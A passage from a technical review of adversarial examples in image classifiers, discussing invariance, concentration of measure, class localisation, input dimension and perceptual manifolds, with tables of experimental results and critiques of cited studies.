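When p = 0.95, the theorem of Kamath and colleagues rules out exceeding 95% accuracy under both the shifts and the attack at once. This is weaker than their conclusion that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is unaffected by the shifts or the attack, so it is right 95% of the time under either. The conflict here comes from weak coordinates that an attacker can reverse, whereas in the striped example it came from the closeness of the orbits.

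The image experiments keep the architecture fixed and vary the training. The table shows results for a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255, and "all rotations" means random angles from the full circle.

| Training | Unaltered images | Rotated images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, all rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.00% |
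| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, all rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then gradual increases in both | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 25 points, but the network's correct answers were no more fragile, as the share that stayed correct under attack rose slightly, from 56% to 60%. Kamath and colleagues avoided part of the loss (last row) by training with rotations first, then increasing the range of rotations and the perturbation budget each time they lowered the learning rate.

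The evidence from ordinary training is stronger. In both standard convolutional networks and rotation-equivariant ones, the average distance from an unrotated test image to the decision boundary shrank as the range of rotations in the training data grew. The rotated training images also had black corners and jagged edges, so the networks had to learn more than pure rotation.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, claim the opposite, that equivariant layers make networks robust without adversarial training. Their ten-layer network, equivariant to rotations by multiples of 90°, kept 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, while an ordinary network with adversarial training kept 54.0%. The VGG network in the table, which had no adversarial training, kept 0.05% at almost the same budget.

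A result this far from earlier ones needs a stronger test. Wang and colleagues report only PGD and an attack with a single gradient step, and both can fail when gradients are uninformative. Their theory does not predict the gain, because it shows only that the gradient has the same length at every member of an orbit, and that length can still be large. For example, the total-brightness rule for the dots has the same gradient everywhere and is fragile everywhere. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a network with both rotation and scale layers was the most robust of five designs. On corrupted versions of those images, however, its accuracy at a budget of 0.01 was 3.0%, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network.

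The two sets of experiments also differ in that Wang and colleagues varied the layers, while Kamath and colleagues varied how invariant the trained classifier was. A network with equivariant layers need not be an invariant classifier, and Kamath and colleagues note that such networks need rotated training images to become nearly invariant.

Invariance helps more directly when the attacker uses the transformation the classifier is invariant to. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

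A lack of invariance can protect a network from an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, flipped attacked ImageNet photographs left to right before classifying them. Accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 rose from 0% to 73.2%, because a perturbation made for one orientation rarely worked in the other. Flipping would not have helped a flip-invariant classifier. But an attacker who knows about the flip can include it when computing the gradient. Lindqvist claims that a version using four transformed copies of each image also resists informed attackers, but many earlier defences with similar claims later failed.

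### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also be too stable. Brightening every pixel except the dot in the black-dot image by 2/(d − 1), or about 0.002 for 32 by 32 pixels, raises the total brightness to 1, the same as that of the white-dot image. The image still shows a black dot on grey, but the total-brightness rule labels both images "white" because the faint change in the background offsets the difference in dot colour.

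*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input that has been changed so that its true label is different but the network's prediction is the same. Only the error-region definition counts such inputs as adversarial examples, because the other definitions require the prediction to change or to differ from the original input's label.

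To find inputs whose true class changes while the network's answer stays the same, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which let them reconstruct the input exactly from the final layer. The network classifies using only a few of the numbers in that layer. They combined those numbers from one input with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new input. On concentric spheres in 100 dimensions with radii of 1 and 10, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer of a network with 100% measured accuracy. On ImageNet, they could give a picture the appearance of a different object while all 1,000 class scores stayed the same. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on a standard ResNet.

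They attribute the failure partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence available. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph beside it.

Training for robustness can cause the same failure. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a perturbation budget can exceed the distance to a real change of class. For example, if the classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, a classifier that labels every inner point correctly and keeps that label for all inputs within 0.4 of the point must label the whole outer sphere "inner".

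They tested this on MNIST, where networks withstand unusually large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, they automatically searched the training set for a digit of another class that came close to it after small rotations and shifts, and used that digit to change the original within the perturbation budget. They also made some examples by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. With an l-infinity budget of 0.4, the automated attacks succeeded 37% of the time and the manual ones 88%.

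One network had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy on the test set within that budget. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the manual ones. The guarantee was valid for the original labels, but those labels no longer fitted the images. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 made more of these errors than undefended networks.

Choosing a smaller budget does not fully solve the problem, because l2 and l-infinity distances do not match what people see. A small change in the right pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger change elsewhere leaves it a 3. If the budget is small enough to exclude the first kind of change, the network may still misclassify images altered by the second. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as the classification task. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all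 images of its own class than to any image of another, so comparing it with one example from each class would always give the correct label.

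## Do natural images meet the assumptions of the toy models?

The theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that probability is spread evenly over the input space. The arguments that robust classifiers exist assume that each class occupies a small region, well away from the others. Photographs clearly violate the first assumption. There is good evidence that each class of photographs occupies a small region, but weaker evidence that these regions are well separated.

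### Even spread

The inevitability theorems require concentration of measure, which researchers quantify on images with a more general concentration function, h(α, ε). This is the smallest probability that a set of probability at least α can have after it is enlarged to include every point within ε of it. Under the error-region definition, a classifier with error rate α has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). No classifier with that error rate can be robust if h is close to 1, but if h is close to α, concentration forces almost no vulnerability beyond the classifier's existing errors.

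MNIST gave an early sign that images are not distributed like points on a sphere. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gilmer and colleagues found a set that contains about 1% of the digits, and that the average l2 distance from the digits to this set is 6.59. An image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1 has a length of at most 28, and even on a sphere of that radius in 784 dimensions, the isoperimetric bound would limit the average distance to such a set to about 2.33.

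Computing h exactly would require knowing the density of the data and searching over every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead estimated h from samples, searching only a restricted family of sets. For l-infinity attacks, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

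In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, each containing all points on one side of a flat cut. On 784 independent normal numbers, where the exact answer is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. Every set the box method found contained all the samples once enlarged. The table gives the probability of the best error set before and after enlargement.

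| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

An error set that depends on a single pixel can grow very little when enlarged. Suppose the set contains every image in which that pixel is darker than some threshold, and the pixel's brightness is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.25. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the pixel by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If the set starts with 5% of the images, enlarging it by this budget raises the share to 6.4%.

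The best CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 6.32% of unaltered images and 26.29% of images attacked at the same budget of 8/255. Concentration makes only about one of those 20 extra percentage points unavoidable. A wider search could only lower the estimate of h, so Prescott and colleagues have good reason to rule out concentration as the main cause of adversarial errors on these datasets.

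They construct this robust classifier by taking the true labels and changing them inside the chosen set. This does not show that anyone can train such a classifier, and they acknowledge that it may not be learnable. No ordinary training method would produce a classifier that fails exactly when one pixel is dark.

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that h ignores the labels. For two round Gaussian classes, they prove that the set that grows least is a half-space on the far side of one class. A classifier with this error set would fail only on points that are far from the boundary and easy to classify.

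To exclude such sets, Zhang and Evans measured how much people disagree about each CIFAR-10 test image. The label uncertainty of an image is one minus the share of people who chose the assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% of people say "cat", 30% say "dog" and the assigned label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.6. The images that leading networks misclassified had much higher uncertainty than random sets of images. When Zhang and Evans required candidate error sets to be similarly uncertain, the estimated limit on robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. But they took the required level from the errors of existing networks, so the lower limit applies to classifiers that make similar errors and is not a property of the images alone.

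Fawzi and colleagues' assumption of a smooth generator is harder to check. Researchers have estimated the smoothness of trained image generators, but Prescott and colleagues point out that the generated images may differ from real ones.

### Classes confined to tiny volumes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be confined to a very small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure requires nearly the opposite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised" instead.

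A class in n dimensions is localised at rate a if some set S contains all but a small share b of the class and has a volume of at most C·exp(−an), for a constant C. The theorem applies to data scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most b under l2 perturbations of size up to ε, at least one class must be localised at rate ε, with at most a share b of it outside S. If all classes are equally common, every class must be localised at this rate, but the share outside S may be as large as b times the number of classes.

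The proof compares the volume of A, the region where the classifier gives one particular label, with the volume of the points in A that keep that label under every perturbation of size up to ε. These points make up A without an outer layer of depth ε. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of enlarged sets, implies that this inner region has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A. With n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

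Localisation is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains all but a share δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists, but the theorem does not show how to learn it from data.

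One of their examples shows how the inevitability theorems can fail to apply to localised data. On a unit sphere, class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point P. Its density rises so steeply towards P that all distances from 0 to 0.1 are equally likely. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A hyperplane separates the classes, and an attacker who can move a point by up to 0.01 can push only 10% of class 1 across it and, in high dimension, almost none of class 2. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information here because the density of class 1 has no maximum.

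Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are localised from the fact that people classify them robustly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this more directly on three collections: VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds), Food-30 (photographs of food) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator). They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with its principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and computed

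λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ), so the unit cube of all possible images has λ = 0. As the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels wide, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. The typical side of a VegSeed box therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

These values make the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derive from its proof, correcting what they call a typo in the published statement, the theorem guarantees that an attack succeeds on a share of at least

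1 − U·exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ)),

where U is the maximum density of the class and γ is now the mean squared change per pixel value. A class inside the box has a maximum density of at least exp(λn), so the guarantee is empty unless γ is larger than roughly λ/π. For Food-30 at 64 pixels, λ/π is 0.49. Two images of random noise differ by a mean square of only 0.17, and real attacks succeeded with less than 0.001.

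The measured values of λ may be too high. A 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 values, but each VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so the researchers made about 30,000 rotated, cropped, filtered or compressed copies per class. With barely more samples than dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent Gaussian samples, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32 pixels, which is much less than the measured rise. The effect may be larger here because altered copies of the same photographs are not independent.

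The boxes also capture little of the difference between classes. At 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for VegSeed as a whole, compared with 2.91 for an average class. Most of the localisation comes from features that all the seed photographs share, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

### More pixels for the same task

A thought experiment isolates the effect of dimension by copying every pixel of an image into a b by b block. This multiplies the number of inputs by b² but leaves the task unchanged. A classifier for the large images can average each block and apply the original classifier to the result. To fool it, an attacker needs an l2 perturbation b times as long as before, which is the same mean squared change per pixel. The largest change needed to any one pixel also stays the same.

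Higher input dimension therefore does not necessarily reduce robustness. The cube theorem does not contradict this, because the copied images, like the concentric spheres, have no volume. Copying only increases their codimension. Shafahi and colleagues tried copying on MNIST, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the results inconclusive because the setting was so simple.

Their own study worked in the other direction, shrinking detailed images to widths of 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels. At each width they trained four network designs, once each with no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising, for a total of 192 networks across the three collections. They attacked each network with many small gradient steps and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most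 robust network at each width, in units of 10⁻⁵, with the equivalent total l2 length in brackets.

| Width in pixels | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66.7 (2.9) | 31.5 (2.0) | 7.11 (0.9) |
| 128 | 10.0 (2.2) | 14.9 (2.7) | 3.75 (1.4) |
| 256 | 7.36 (3.8) | 8.65 (4.1) | 0.65 (1.1) |
| 400 | 4.32 (4.6) | 5.66 (5.2) | 0.33 (1.3) |

From the smallest images to the largest, the required change per pixel fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB. By this measure, attacks became easier even as the classes became more localised. The total length of the perturbation mostly grew, but by far less than the factor of 6.25 that pixel copying would give.

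A network could avoid this loss of robustness on the same data by averaging each 400-pixel image down to 64 pixels and applying the more robust 64-pixel classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared change per pixel, so an attacker would have to change the large image by at least as much per pixel as the small one. However, accuracy on unaltered images would typically fall, since it was typically lower for small images. The networks trained on large images may have gained accuracy from fine details that an attacker can easily reverse.

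Results from one of the four designs suggest that extra pixels also help the attacker directly. This design resizes every image to 224 pixels and passes it to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's weights stay fixed, and only a small classifier on top is trained for the task. On Food-30, without a defence, the change needed to fool this design still fell from 0.40 to 0.06 (in the table's units) as the original images got larger. Resizing a small image blurs the perturbation along with the picture, so the attacker cannot use fine patterns. But the larger images also contain more real detail, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

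Making the network give a particular wrong answer, rather than any wrong answer, took a mean squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, averaged over target classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed becomes negligible in high dimension, but their proof assumes a bounded density, which their own measurements contradict. The ratio fell as resolution increased on VegSeed and Food-30, but not on ResynthDB.

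They conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability, but leave open whether geometry, the structure of real images or network design is mainly responsible.

### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart in the l-infinity norm, more than three times the 0.062 separation required for robustness at the usual perturbation budget.

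Classes can overlap even when their samples are far apart, as in the example with 10,000 weak coordinates. This can also happen when the classes have few dimensions. Suppose that two overlapping classes each have 20 dimensions. The share of pairs closer than a small distance r is then proportional to r²⁰. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, N, the smallest distance shrinks only like 1/N^(1/10). Reducing it from 0.212 to 0.062 would take about 200,000 times as many images, or roughly ten billion. A gap of 0.212 among 50,000 images is therefore compatible with overlapping classes.

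Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider Pal and colleagues' separation condition generally impossible to check for real images. Human judgements suggest that it holds for most but not all CIFAR-10 images. People disagree about the labels of some unaltered images, and some of the attacked images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study no longer matched their labels.

### How many dimensions a class has

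The figure of 20 dimensions comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They compared the photographs in a class with a network's perceptual manifold for that class, which they define as all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the class. To sample from this manifold, they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised this probability until it passed 0.9.

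They estimate dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If k variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. Directions with little variance each add little to the ratio. For example, one variance of 1 and 99 variances of 0.01 give a ratio of 3.9, although the data vary in 100 directions.

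The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface with d dimensions, the second distance is more than t times the first with probability t^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20. In high dimensions, this method underestimates the dimension unless it uses an enormous number of samples.

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
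|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The paper's main comparison, 20 dimensions against 3,060 out of 3,072, mixes the two estimates, but either one alone shows a very large difference. On ImageNet, with 150,528 dimensions, the participation ratio was about 20 for photographs of a class and over 130,000 for an ordinary network.

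The low dimension estimates for photographs support toy distributions whose data lie on low-dimensional surfaces, but they weaken the comparison with Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a set with 1% of the probability can be about half a radius from a typical point, compared with a tenth of a radius in 500 dimensions.

The high figures for networks are harder to interpret. The images that satisfy an inequality such as "probability above 0.9" form a solid region, which has all 3,072 dimensions whether the network is robust or fragile. The figures differ because some sets of samples spread more widely than others, and that spread depends on where the samples start. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the samples from the ordinary network. The result shows that this network accepts something close to almost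 any noise image, but it does not measure the region's dimension.

The photographs also don't cover all the images that a person would accept. People still recognise a cat when a little random noise is added to every pixel, and these noisy pictures vary in all 3,072 dimensions.

### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions comes closer to every image, which makes attacks easier. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

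(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the point differs from the same coordinate of the centre by a mean square of 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, all of this difference remains, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the typical distance from the centre is √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers about R of it.

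With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 at full dimension when the radii range from 6 to 30. The formula gives about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but an exact calculation for these radii agrees with their figure. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still four times the longest perturbation allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so the ellipsoid shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

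A full-dimensional region comes close to most images only if it is also large. For a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of 468, almost as large as for a single point.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower estimated dimensions, and their samples had to move further from the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest participation ratios were recognisable. For one network with 71% robust accuracy, these included deer, dogs and horses, with ratios from 80 to 140. Samples from less robust networks looked like noise.

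Part of this pattern follows from the method. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a short distance and leaves the noise almost unchanged, so the participation ratio stays high. If the network is harder to fool, the search moves further and alters the statistics of the noise more. This would link distance and estimated dimension even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

The probability threshold may also favour the result. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes many real photographs for the robust networks but few for the ordinary one. The mismatch is greater still for CLIP, which has no class probabilities. The researchers instead required a similarity score of 0.6, while real photographs typically reach only about 0.3.

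Moderate robustness does not require low dimension, at least as these methods measure it. One network had 43% robust accuracy although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Adversarial training could also produce both trends by making networks less sensitive to small changes. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension of the inputs it accepts, so a stronger test would train a network to do this without using attacked images and then measure whether robust accuracy rises.
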